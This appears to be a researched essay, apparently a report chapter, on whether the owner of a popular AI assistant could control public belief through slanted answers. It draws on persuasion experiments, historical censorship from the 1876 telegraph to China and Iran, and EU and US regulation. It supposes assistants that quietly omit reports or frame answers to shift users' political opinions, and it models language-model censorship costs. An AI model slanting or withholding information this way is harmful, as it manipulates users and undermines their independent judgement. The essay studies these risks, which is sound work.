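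Framing can change people's choices even when the facts stay the same. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked to chatbots that gave consistent, accurate information, but some of the chatbots stressed pacifist values and others stressed saving public money. The difference in emphasis changed how participants wanted to spend a defence budget.

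An assistant can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which popular chatbots' summaries, written in reply to simple questions about historical events, shifted readers' social and political opinions. Dolan (2026) notes in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* that the questions were neutral and the facts were accurate. Fact-checking the summaries would therefore not catch this kind of influence.

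Writing aids are even less obvious, because the user seems to be the one expressing an opinion. In an experiment by Maurice Jakesch, more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people with a slanted writing assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it as people who wrote without AI. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held its opinion.

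*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) repeated this kind of test with 2,582 people, most of whom did not notice the slant. *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* (Particle.news) reports that opinions moved by about half a point on a 1-to-5 scale, even among people who rejected the suggested text. That is an eighth of the scale, which would make the effect about as large as the AI's in the 2026 debates. The scales are too different for an exact comparison, but slanted help is not much weaker than open argument.

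Telling people that the writing assistant might be biased did not meaningfully reduce its influence. A more specific warning worked better in an experiment on open persuasion. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to talk 2,144 Americans out of economic beliefs that most economists reject. Some participants first read that ChatGPT was biased against their own party and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from the other side. The conversation changed their views 28 per cent less than those of people who read no warning. The warned participants also wrote more and argued back more.

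An owner's reputation limits an AI's influence, but nearly three-quarters of the persuasive effect remained after the harshest warning. The warning also reduced the influence of an AI arguing for the view most economists hold. Politicians who want people to distrust an accurate assistant can use similar warnings.

### The order of sources and the missing ones

Concern about how sources are chosen began before chatbots. In 2015 the psychologist Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants read about two candidates on a mock search engine. All of them could open the same web pages, but one group saw pages favouring the first candidate at the top and another saw pages favouring the second. Epstein and Robertson concluded that a biased ranking could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20 per cent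 or more, usually without their noticing.

That percentage is the growth in the number of people who choose the favoured side, not the share of all voters who change their minds. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, a later replication that Epstein co-wrote, includes an experiment on opinions about whether people are born gay or choose to be. Before searching, 135 participants in the two groups with biased results held the view their results would favour. Afterwards 159 did, an increase of 17.8 per cent. If 100 people were evenly divided, the same growth would take the favoured side from 50 to about 59, or nine percentage points. On an 11-point scale, the experiment's participants moved by about one point.

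There is good reason to doubt that the order of search results alone changes people's opinions. In 2021 Tim Draws and colleagues at Delft University of Technology gave people search results with equal numbers of pages on each side of a debate and changed only the ranking. Opinions shifted by the same amount whatever the order. Further analysis suggested that people tended to adopt the view held by most of the pages they read. A biased ranking may therefore work mainly by keeping people from opening pages on the other side.

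An assistant reads the pages for its user, so it can do that far more thoroughly. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* tested single spoken answers from a simulated voice assistant on 1,138 American voters. One biased answer increased support for the favoured candidate by more than 40 per cent on Epstein's measure. But the candidates were Australian, and the participants knew almost nothing else about them. When Epstein and Robertson tested Indian voters during a real election campaign, biased search rankings had a smaller effect than on Americans choosing between Australian candidates.

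Most of the experiments measure opinions on familiar subjects that people have already heard argued over, such as immigration or rent control. In the river story, the resident hasn't heard that the factory poisoned the river, so the assistant doesn't have to persuade her of anything. If the assistant is her only source, leaving out the report might determine what she believes almost completely, but only until someone else, such as a neighbour, mentions the dead fish.

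### Why the laboratory may exaggerate

The participants in these experiments were attentive because researchers paid them to be. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), for example, they had to stay on each page for at least 30 seconds. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could leave after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but they stayed for seven on average. Even so, they had signed up for a paid survey, and the researchers doubt that many people would hold long, demanding conversations about politics with an AI in their own time.

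Nobody argued against the AI, either. During a real campaign, a voter who has just heard the case for the factory's permit may see a poster opposing the permit on the way home. Vargiu and Nai make this point and add that people can avoid sources they dislike. They give less than one percentage point as a realistic estimate of how much political advertising changes vote choices. An AI's arguments might have little more effect if they reached voters as one message among hundreds.

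Most experiments also inflate the effect by measuring opinions within minutes of the conversation, when it is largest. An owner could exploit this to win an election by waiting until the last week, but would have to keep persuading people to gain lasting control.

### Why it may understate

The owner of a popular assistant could easily renew the persuasive effect. People in the experiments usually had one conversation, or a few on different subjects, with an AI they had no history with. Someone who asks the same assistant about her health, her work and the news every day has far more contact with it. If it has been right about her car and her tax return, she may trust it on other subjects too. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages within an existing relationship can be unusually effective, but they meant relationships between people. It is unknown whether the same is true of a familiar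 assistant.

Knowing about the person being persuaded has made surprisingly little difference so far. In the 2025 experiments, giving models information such as a participant's age, party and reasons for holding an opinion added only 0.4 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But these models had only a few facts about each person. An agent that had read years of somebody's email might know which friend's opinion she respects or what she fears most about losing the factory's jobs.

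Repeated exposure to a biased AI has had more effect, though on a task unrelated to politics. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged 300 times whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and each time saw the answer of an AI biased towards "sad". When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time. Their first judgements also became more biased as the trials went on.

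If the effects of repeated conversations add up, they could shift beliefs much further than a single conversation does. Suppose each conversation moves someone by 5 points, and 40 per cent of the accumulated shift remains after each month, roughly as in the 2025 follow-up. With one conversation a month, the total shift just after each conversation levels off at 5 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 8 points. With one a week, about 81 per cent of the shift remains from one conversation to the next, and the total levels off at about 26 points.

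The weekly figure is almost certainly too high, since it assumes that the fiftieth conversation works as well as the first. By then, people will have heard the arguments, and those open to them will already have changed their minds. But the calculation may also underestimate how long the effect lasts. At a steady loss of 60 per cent a month, nothing measurable would have remained after ten months, yet about a seventh of the AI's original effect was still present in the 2026 follow-up. Part of the effect apparently lasts much longer than the rest.

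### From one user to the whole public

The effect on a whole population is the average shift among the people an assistant reaches, multiplied by their share of the public. Take a shift of five points, which is less than half of the AI's immediate effect in 2026 but more than twice what was left months later. About a tenth of the public uses chatbots for news each week. If the slant reached all of them and nobody else, the average opinion would move by

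0.10 × 5 = 0.5 points.

Even a small shift in votes could decide a close election. Opinion scores don't translate directly into votes, but if five in every hundred of these chatbot users changed sides, that would be 0.5 per cent of all voters. Each of them would take a vote from one side and give it to the other, so the gap between the sides would change by one percentage point. Joe Biden won Georgia, Arizona and Wisconsin in 2020 by less than 0.7 points each.

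The table varies the assumptions. Its last row uses the 16 points that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated for their most persuasive set-up, as a stand-in for what an assistant might achieve if nobody contradicted it.

| Scenario | Share of public reached | Shift among them | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| All who use chatbots for news | 10% | 5 | 0.5 |
| Only users of one assistant, with 60% of that use | 6% | 5 | 0.3 |
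| All chatbot news users, months after a single conversation | 10% | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| Everyone, all slanted the same way | 100% | 5 | 5 |
| Everyone, but 40% use a rival slanted the other way | 100% | 5 in opposite directions | 1 |
| Everyone, with no rival voices | 100% | 16 | 16 |

If everyone uses a slanted assistant, its effect on beliefs is ten times larger, but a rival with 40% of the market cancels most of that gain. Even a dishonest or mediocre rival can do this by slanting its answers the other way, and people who use both assistants might notice that they disagree.

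A shift of 16 points would let an owner win most elections and referendums that were at all close, but it would not give the owner control over what people believe. In the 2026 experiments, 48 per cent of the people who had opposed a policy supported it after 14 minutes of text conversation with the AI. That is a remarkable result, but slightly more than half were not persuaded, even though no one argued the other side. A leader could govern with this much support, though a large minority would still disagree and be able to say why.

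### The experiment nobody has run

All these estimates come from people who had already formed their opinions through years of newspapers, teachers, friends and arguments, and the AI had to work against those influences. Nobody has tested what happens when people depend on a single slanted source for years. The longest follow-up measured how much of the effect of brief conversations remained ten months later, not the effect of ten months of use.

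A proper test would randomly assign some people to get nearly all their information from one slanted assistant. No ethics committee would approve it, and few volunteers would keep to the rules. An assistant's owner could run a milder version without asking anyone, by slanting the answers given to a random group of users and watching what they did. In a similar experiment during the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million users a message encouraging them to vote. Researchers who worked with the company estimated that the message brought out about 340,000 extra voters. The experiment tested turnout rather than belief, but an AI company could learn a great deal about its own influence in the same way, and outsiders might never see the results.

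Long dependence could also weaken people's ability to resist. Marchal and colleagues warn of "cognitive deskilling", the loss of mental skills that people no longer practise. Someone who hasn't compared two accounts of an event for ten years may be worse at it than the participants in these experiments were. A child who learned about the world mainly from one assistant would have much less to compare its answers with. The warning is plausible, but it is a prediction that Marchal and colleagues did not test. The nearest evidence comes from countries where the state controlled the newspapers, schools and broadcasters for decades.

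## How complete has control been where a state held the channels?

### The telegraph in the election of 1876

An AI company is more like a private company with a near-monopoly on news than like any state censor, and the United States had such a company in the 1870s. Western Union owned the only nationwide telegraph network and carried the reports of a single news service, the Associated Press (AP), which supplied many newspapers with most of their national and foreign news. *America's First Lesson in the Power and Peril of Concentrated Control* (2013), an extract from the legal scholar Tim Wu's book *The Master Switch*, describes how both companies helped Rutherford B. Hayes, the Republican candidate for president in 1876. The AP praised Hayes, left out his scandals and ran nothing favourable about his rivals. Western Union promised its customers privacy but secretly showed their telegrams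 to Hayes's campaign. Wu thinks Hayes might never have become president without that help.

Even so, Hayes lost the popular vote. The Democrat, Samuel Tilden, won 4,300,590 votes to Hayes's 4,036,298, according to American Heritage (1960), or 51.6 per cent of the votes for the two men. Many newspapers openly backed a party, so Democrats could read their own. The historian Menahem Blondheim found the AP's coverage extremely biased towards Hayes, according to Blevins's summary of his book in *News Over the Wires*. But Blevins notes that the AP's monopoly wasn't necessarily complete or stable, and that the AP constantly had to negotiate with Western Union.

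Officials, rather than people reading the news, decided the 1876 presidential election for Rutherford B. Hayes. Republican-controlled boards in Florida and Louisiana threw out enough Democratic votes to give him both states, and South Carolina's board also declared him the winner. Democrats had used violence and threats to keep Black citizens, who mostly supported Republicans, from voting, so nobody knows how an honest election would have ended. A commission of eight Republicans and seven Democrats then awarded Hayes every disputed electoral vote, and he won by 185 to 184.

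Reading the Democrats' telegrams could have helped Hayes's party work out on election night which states it might still claim, but Republicans had other ways to find out. American Heritage reports that leading Democrats alerted *The New York Times*, a Republican paper, by asking it about the returns from the three southern states. The Reconstruction Era's *Counting the Vote in 1876*, which draws on research by the historian Jerome Sternstein, adds that Dan Sickles, a former Union general, had already studied the returns at party headquarters and telegraphed Republicans in the doubtful states.

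Western Union also resisted when Congress demanded telegrams from both parties. According to Jepsen (2014), in *Reversing the whispering gallery of Dionysius*, it gave up about 3,000 only after the Speaker of the House threatened its executives with prison. Jepsen concludes that this dispute had little effect on the outcome. He doesn't mention secret leaks to Hayes, but his account concerns the telegrams that Congress demanded, so it doesn't disprove the leaks. Wu notes in *The Love of Monopoly* that the historian Richard John also found evidence of Western Union's political meddling. The leaks are therefore plausible, but the case that they decided the election is weak.

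The telephone eventually overtook Western Union. *Are Those Who Ignore History Doomed to Repeat It?*, by Decherney, Ensmenger and Yoo, reports that the company turned down the telephone patents for $100,000, later offered 250 times as much without success, and became part of the Bell telephone system. Bell was also a monopoly, but the sociologist Paul Starr argues in The American Prospect (2011) that free expression did not decline under it, because the law required Bell to treat all customers and their messages alike. Western Union had no such duty in 1876. An AI company that owned a popular assistant could do much of what Western Union did, including reading its opponents' messages, but it would need officials on its side to overturn an election.

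### German radio before and after 1933

The German state controlled political broadcasting under both the Weimar Republic, the democracy founded in 1919, and the Nazis. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) uses this unusual case to compare radio used against the Nazis with radio used for them. Until 1929, radio carried little politics. The Weimar government then added political news in its own favour and denied the Nazis airtime. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the stations broadcast Nazi propaganda.

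Adena and colleagues estimated signal strength in each town from the position and power of the transmitters, then compared how the Nazi vote changed in places with better and worse reception. Before 1933, the party gained less where people could receive radio, but in the election of March 1933 it gained more there.

| Election | Nazi vote | Estimated vote without radio | Effect of radio (percentage points) |
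|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930, with pro-government radio | 18.2% | 22.3% | −4.1 |
| March 1933, with pro-Nazi radio | 43.9% | 41.0% | +2.9 |

Five weeks of propaganda thus explain about a quarter of the party's gain since the previous November. The effect might have been larger with more time, and few of the poor workers whom the propaganda mainly targeted owned a radio. But the Nazis were also arresting Communist leaders, attacking Social Democratic meetings and restricting the press. Hitler gained control of radio through his office as chancellor, although the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, later claimed that the Nazis could not have taken power without it.

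Once the dictatorship was secure, its radio broadcasts had opposite effects in different places. Adena and colleagues identified places with long-standing antisemitism partly from records of pogroms in 1348–1350, during the Black Death. In those places, better radio reception was associated with more antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* and more deportations of Jews, many of which followed denunciations by neighbours. Where a sizeable Jewish community had lived without such hostility, radio reduced both the letters and the deportations.

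The broadcasts reduced hostility towards Jews in some places, which they shouldn't have done if they had only signalled that nobody would punish attacks. Adena and colleagues therefore conclude that at least some listeners changed their minds, towards the message or away from it. This is some evidence against decisive control, because the government had closed every independent newspaper and could put the same programme into every house with a radio, yet its broadcasts made listeners in some places harder to persuade.

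### Typewriters and short-wave radios

The Soviet Union had much longer to influence its citizens. By the 1980s nearly everyone there had grown up with state schools, newspapers and broadcasters. The censorship office read texts before publication, and libraries kept forbidden books in closed collections. The state even revised books that people already owned. After the secret police chief Lavrentiy Beria fell from power in 1953, subscribers to the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* received instructions to cut out the article on him and replace it with new pages on the Bering Sea and other subjects. The original article survived in copies abroad and in those of any subscriber who didn't remove it.

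Soviet dissidents got around censorship with samizdat, or "self-publishing". Someone typed a banned text with several sheets of carbon paper and passed the copies to friends, a few of whom typed it again. More than sixty issues of *A Chronicle of Current Events*, which recorded arrests and trials, appeared this way from 1968 into the early 1980s, although the KGB, the secret police, repeatedly jailed its editors and once stopped publication for well over a year.

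A simple model explains how the police could limit samizdat without finding every copy. Suppose each typing produces 5 copies, 4 people read each copy, and 6 per cent of readers type it again. Each typing then leads to

5 × 4 × 0.06 = 1.2 further typings,

and the text keeps spreading. If arrests frighten half of those typists into stopping, the figure falls to 0.6. One typing will then lead to an average of only 2.5 typings in all, counting the first, and about 50 readings. The text survives in somebody's drawer, but most of the country never hears of it. The state has failed to control storage and still kept control over what most people can find.

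The BBC, Voice of America and Radio Liberty broadcast to the Soviet Union in Russian and other local languages, and Radio Liberty read samizdat, banned writing that circulated in typed copies, on air. For most of the period from 1948 to 1988, the authorities jammed at least some of these stations with noise. Jamming worked fairly well in city centres and worse in the countryside. R. Eugene Parta, who ran Radio Liberty's audience research, estimated from interviews with more than 50,000 Soviet travellers that roughly a quarter of adults listened to Western stations in a typical week in the 1980s. The figure is approximate because travellers were better off and more trusted by the state than other citizens, and Parta could adjust for only some of these differences.

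When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government told the country nothing for two days, until after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Western radio then gave Soviet listeners details that their own stations withheld. Fallout is hard to censor because foreign instruments can measure it. Censors usually managed to hide a secret trial in a provincial town, which left no evidence that could be detected from abroad.

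Access to foreign media did not always weaken a regime. Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller compared East Germans who could watch West German television with people around Dresden, where reception was poor. Those who could watch it were, if anything, more satisfied with life under communism, most likely because they enjoyed the entertainment. A government can lose control of a channel with little harm to itself if people don't use it to learn about politics.

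### An uncensored internet for 1,800 students

Yuyu Chen and David Yang studied that possibility in China. For 18 months from late 2015, they followed about 1,800 students at two universities in Beijing. They gave some of the students free access to a tool for getting around the Great Firewall, and a control group did not receive it. To encourage some of those with access to read foreign news, they also sent them newsletters and paid them to answer quizzes for four months. The students could find the answers on the Chinese-language site of *The New York Times*, which China blocks.

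Free access alone had almost no effect. Nearly half of the students who were offered the tool never activated it, and almost none of the others spent time on blocked news sites. Students who were also encouraged with payments began to read foreign news and kept doing so after the payments stopped. They learned about events the state had censored, trusted the government less and became more pessimistic about the Chinese economy. When the free access ended, about 23 per cent of the newly exposed students paid to keep it.

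Students also told their roommates what they had read, but not often enough to spread it far. Chen and Yang put their results into a model and found that Chinese censorship could survive even if many more citizens gained an uncensored connection. Curiosity limited the spread of information here, much as courage limited the spread of samizdat.

These students attended elite universities in the capital, so other citizens might react differently, and Chen and Yang could measure only the students' political intentions. But few experiments have given so many people access to uncensored news for so long. The results help answer a question that the persuasion experiments left open about people who have depended on slanted sources for years. The students had grown up under censorship, yet their views changed within months. Their demand for other sources was low because they didn't know what they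 were missing, and a few months of quizzes raised it.

An assistant's owner could benefit from the same lack of interest. If a popular assistant leaves out the story about the poisoned river, residents can still find it on the newspaper's website within seconds, but they may not look without an incentive.

### Fear, friction and flooding

In her 2018 book *Censored*, Margaret Roberts, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, explains why such porous censorship works. She distinguishes three methods. Fear is the threat of punishment for spreading or reading information. Friction makes information slower, more expensive or harder to reach, for example by blocking a website or removing a page from search results. Flooding surrounds information with so much other material that people pay less attention to it.

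China uses fear mainly against journalists, activists and people with large followings. Threatening everybody would take a lot of resources and reveal which subjects worried the government. Most people instead meet small obstacles, which many don't recognise as censorship because a page that fails to load may just be broken. Someone with a strong reason can get past these obstacles, but they are enough to stop everyone else.

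Friction can backfire when it is sudden, so a censor does better to block a service before people get used to having it. China blocked Instagram in September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. William Hobbs and Roberts found that the block led millions of Chinese users to install virtual private networks (VPNs), which route traffic through servers elsewhere. The VPNs also let them open everything else the government had blocked. Many joined Twitter and Facebook, and some who had shown no interest in politics began to follow Chinese activists.

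To measure flooding, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Roberts analysed leaked emails from a district propaganda office. They estimated that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million social media comments a year. Most of these comments praise the country or change the subject rather than argue with critics, and they appear in bursts when the government fears protests.

A company acting alone can use only two of these methods, friction and flooding, to much effect. It can make a story hard to find and bury it under other material, and an AI assistant does both with very little effort by writing an answer about something else. The company has no police to frighten the reporter who wrote the story or the neighbour who passes it on. Friction works as well as it does in China partly because fear has already silenced the people who would help others get around it.

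### Cutting off a whole country

Governments that find filtering inadequate can disconnect everybody from the internet. Iran did so on the evening of 8 January 2026, during its largest protests in years. NetBlocks, a group that monitors internet access, measured connectivity at about 1 per cent of normal. Phone service also failed in many places.

Information still leaked out. Some Iranians had smuggled in Starlink satellite terminals, and others travelled towards the borders to pick up foreign mobile signals. Within days, news organisations abroad had videos of rows of body bags at a forensic centre in Kahrizak, south of Tehran. The authorities jammed satellite signals and searched for the terminals, whose owners risked prison. The government later acknowledged more than 3,000 deaths, while human rights groups counted thousands more.

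The shutdown therefore failed to hide the killings from the world, but it was much more effective at stopping Iranians from finding one another, learning which streets were dangerous or telling relatives that they were alive. It also delayed any reliable count of the dead by weeks. For a government that wanted to break up a protest, a few days of near-total control over transmission may have been more useful than years of partial control.

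Iranian officials put the losses from the shutdown at tens of millions of dollars a day, so the nearly three weeks before the government began to restore access would have cost hundreds of millions. Iran could hold out that long partly because it had spent years building a domestic network that let banks and some other services run without a connection to the outside world. Russia has prepared for something similar. Harvard University's Belfer Center described a Russian strategy to keep 95 per cent of the country's domestic traffic within its borders by 2020.

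Afghanistan had no such network. When the Taliban cut the country's fibre-optic connections on 29 September 2025, connectivity also fell to about 1 per cent. Flights stopped, banks couldn't make payments, and the United Nations mission had to rely on radios and a few satellite links. The connection returned after two days. Near-total control over transmission is possible, but the more complete a shutdown is, the sooner the government's own supporters need it to end. Filtering does less damage, which is why China can keep it up for decades.

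### Censorship with fewer censors

Censors have usually had more material than their staff could read. In May 1861, at the start of the American Civil War, US marshals seized copies of every telegram sent in major cities over the previous year to look for Confederate sympathisers. Jepsen reports that they seized more than 255,000 telegrams in Chicago alone, and that the search produced little useful intelligence. In 2013 a state-run Chinese newspaper estimated that about two million people were monitoring opinion online.

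Language models greatly reduce this work. Suppose people in a country post 500 million messages a day, and one in a thousand is forbidden. At five seconds per message, it would take about 87,000 full-time staff to read them all. A small model that processes 200 tokens per message would cost $10,000 a day at 10 cents per million tokens. Suppose the model catches 95 per cent of the forbidden messages and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others.

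| What happens each day | Messages |
|---|---|
| Forbidden messages caught | 475,000 |
| Forbidden messages missed | 25,000 |
| Permitted messages wrongly flagged | about 5 million |

More than nine in ten of the flagged messages would be innocent. The censor could hire about 950 people to check the flagged messages, or delete them all and risk the kind of irritation that drove Instagram's users to VPNs. A government that tolerated a few thousand more complaints could manage with almost no staff. But 25,000 forbidden messages would still get through every day, and people could copy and spread any of them.

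These figures are invented, but governments are clearly moving in this direction. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked set of 133,000 examples from a system that used a language model to find sensitive Chinese posts. Its targets included complaints about corrupt local police and rural poverty, as well as obvious subjects such as Taiwan. The newest entries dated from December 2024, and nobody established who ran the system or how well it worked. In December 2025 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, reported that Chinese platforms use AI to sort posts while people still judge difficult cases. It also found that China was developing models for languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan, which few of its censors can read. Forbes Russia reported in January 2026 that Russia's internet regulator planned to spend about 2.3 billion roubles, a little under $30 million, on machine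 learning to filter traffic.

AI hasn't yet replaced people in controlling information. In February 2026 OpenAI described a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked for help with reports on a campaign to silence critics at home and abroad. OpenAI said the campaign involved hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. It came to light because one of the staff typed the details into ChatGPT, which is run by an American company.

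People who carry out censorship or surveillance can also refuse orders or reveal what they are doing. Police in New York secretly tapped telephones from 1895 until 1916, when, according to Jepsen, a Catholic member of the squad who felt guilty about listening to a priest told a state senate committee. In August 1991, hardliners trying to seize power in Moscow shut most newspapers and controlled state television, but journalists on the main evening news broadcast a report that showed Boris Yeltsin on a tank, calling for resistance. The coup collapsed within three days, for many reasons besides that report.

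An automated censor would have cut the report if its instructions covered it, without the guilt a person might feel. This seems more important than the saving in wages. A ruler who needs 87,000 censors has to keep most of them loyal, or at least obedient, but one who needs 950 can choose relatives and party members. The machines would still need engineers to maintain them, who can also leak information. In September 2025 someone published more than 100,000 documents from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that had sold filtering equipment to governments including those of Myanmar and Pakistan.

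### What AI gives the reader

The same technology also helps readers. A student in Beijing who gets past the firewall no longer needs good English to read a British newspaper, because a browser will translate it well enough in seconds. AI can also help find gaps in the filter. In 2019 researchers at the University of Maryland tested Geneva, a program that evolved ways of slightly altering internet traffic so that a censor's equipment failed to recognise it. It found dozens that worked in China, India or Kazakhstan. Censors can close each gap once they notice it, and with better AI they will probably notice sooner. Neither side has a clear lasting advantage.

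Network filters cannot reach an AI model that runs offline. A useful open-weight model now takes up a few gigabytes, so it fits on a memory stick and runs on a good laptop. A dissident could ask it about the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 without leaving a trace on any network. Samizdat typists had to choose which book to copy, whereas a single model file can answer questions on thousands of subjects, though it may get some answers wrong.

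But such a model has no information about events after its training, so it would have been no use to an Iranian who wanted to know what had happened in Kahrizak the day before. Many of the most popular open-weight models are also Chinese and, unless retrained, give evasive answers to questions about Chinese politics. The results from Beijing suggest that availability matters less than interest. A citizen who never used a free VPN probably won't install a language model to read about politics. Translation may matter more, because people already use it for shopping, games and films and could come across news along the way.

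### Police and borders

The reader's tools also depend on a device the reader controls. In 2025 the BBC examined a smartphone smuggled out of North Korea the year before. When a reporter typed the Korean for "South Korea", the phone replaced it with "puppet state". It also took a screenshot every five minutes and stored it in a folder that the user could see but not open. Such a phone can record a forbidden file while someone reads it, even if the state never intercepted the file on a network.

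North Korea has come as close as any country to decisive control over information, with very little AI. Most citizens have no access to the global internet, and state-approved radios and televisions receive only state stations. People still watch South Korean dramas on memory sticks and cards that traders carry in from China. The government tightened the border during the Covid-19 pandemic, and a 2020 law allows it to execute people who distribute large amounts of such material. Both measures seem to have made foreign media scarcer, but the evidence comes mainly from refugees, and far fewer people now escape.

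Google or Apple could add similar software to its phones, but customers could switch to other devices, and security researchers would analyse the software and publish what they found. A North Korean who wants a different phone has to smuggle one past armed guards and hide it from neighbours whom the state expects to inform on one another.

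## Could governments, rivals and users stop a leader, and would they?

A company that put such software on its phones would also face courts, competitors and governments. The argument that an AI leader could gain decisive control depends on all of them acting too late or too weakly. The leader's advantage might last only months, so its opponents would have to act within that time or have defences ready beforehand. Legal action against technology companies usually takes years, but in 2026 the US government punished an AI developer within a week.

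### What European law requires of ChatGPT

The European Union's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, which enforces the act, designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission considers ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it can search the web to answer questions.

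OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It must assess and reduce the risks ChatGPT poses, including those to elections, public security and fundamental rights. According to Search Engine Journal, an outside auditor must also examine the service every year, and OpenAI must give data to researchers vetted by regulators. The maximum fine is 6 per cent of the company's worldwide annual revenue.

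Access to data may matter more than the fine, because outsiders who test assistants usually see only the answers to their own questions. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch is already using the same right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Researchers might use it to learn how often ChatGPT leaves out a particular newspaper across millions of conversations.

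But the designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, and many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the law could still cover those conversations, though the Commission hasn't yet decided. The gap is serious because a slant can come from the model itself. When Parikh turned off web search, for example, GPT's slant toward Democrats apparently came from the model.

The act also doesn't forbid slanted answers. It requires OpenAI to look for risks and reduce them, and the Commission judges whether it has done enough. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would face a fine of at most $3 billion, which an owner determined to control a country's politics might consider worth paying.

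The leader's home government may side with it against a foreign regulator. In December 2025 the US State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the act, from entering the country. It accused him and four other Europeans of trying to censor Americans.

### Opening Google's data and phones to rivals

Another European law, the Digital Markets Act, makes the largest technology companies open parts of their services to competitors. Google has had to offer its search data to other search engines since March 2024. But to protect users' privacy, it removed between 90 and 100 per cent of unique queries, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, and its terms excluded AI chatbots. Few competitors took up the offer. After two years of talks, the Commission issued a binding decision on 16 July 2026 specifying what Google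 must share: what people typed, which results they saw, in what order, and which ones they clicked.

Chatbots that search the web can now qualify to receive Google's data. A company needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU, and must either have offered search there for two years or have raised more than €50 million. Independent auditors will check its safeguards before it receives any data and every year afterwards. The price covers Google's cost of sharing plus a reasonable return. Recipients may use the data only to improve their search services, and may not train general-purpose AI models on it.

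A rival could learn from Google's click data which pages best answer a question, and so become a better substitute for Google. But Google will withhold queries that contain rare terms, such as full names and street addresses, and will make sure that each user in the data shares a location, device type and language with at least 999 others. The data will therefore probably help more with common questions than with rare ones, such as a question about a small town's river.

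The EU decision may also help the company that already owns the most popular assistant. CNA's *Google asks EU court to suspend order* lists OpenAI among the rivals that would benefit. The decision would weaken Google's hold on search but would not limit whichever company leads in assistants. Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI could become subject to the Digital Markets Act later.

A second decision on the same day concerned Android, which 60 per cent of EU users have on their phones. From July 2027 these users will be able to wake a competing assistant by voice and let it carry out tasks in their apps, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). This would weaken one advantage Google has over rivals with better models. However, Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) notes that rivals will need certification,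 run by Google, for five of the twelve features covered.

According to Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026), Google has appealed against both decisions and asked for the search-data order to be suspended until the court rules. Google argues that sharing the data would seriously harm users' privacy. The concern is fair, since searches can reveal illnesses, debts and affairs, but an appeal would also help a company that only wanted more time.

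### How long American law has taken

The US Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020. A federal judge ruled against the company in 2024 and later ordered it to supply rivals with data and search results. In October 2026, nearly a year after his final order, he complained in court that preparations were still delayed, according to *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* (Koenig, 2026). Perlman (2026) reports in *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* that an appeals court will hear arguments in January.

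The judge also let Google keep paying Apple and others to promote its search engine. State enforcers want the appeals court to ban payments for default placement. They argue that Google can otherwise use the profits of its past conduct to buy "tomorrow's defaults" (*States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, Dreid, 2026). Google could also use those profits to buy a default position for an AI assistant.

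The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has moved faster. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that a senior official confirmed a broad inquiry on 30 September, the day after technology executives signed voluntary commitments at the White House. Within about two weeks, the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, as Axios first reported. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* says the agency wants documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. It also reports that eight state attorneys general have separately sued OpenAI under consumer protection law.

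These cases concern harm to consumers, not market power, but they could still affect a slanted assistant, because a company that secretly slanted answers it advertised as impartial might be deceiving its customers in the legal sense. The FTC would need evidence of the slant. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on a White House AI task force that Engadget describes as more interested in promoting the American industry than in regulating it.

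The table compares the speed of these measures. The advertising case in its first row comes from *EU High Court Adviser Backs Bulk Of €1.5B Google Fine* (Koenig, 2026).

| Measure | Starting point | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU fine over Google's advertising contracts | Commission fined Google in 2019 | Still before the EU's highest court |
| US search monopoly case | Justice Department sued in October 2020 | Remedies unfinished; appeal in January 2027 |
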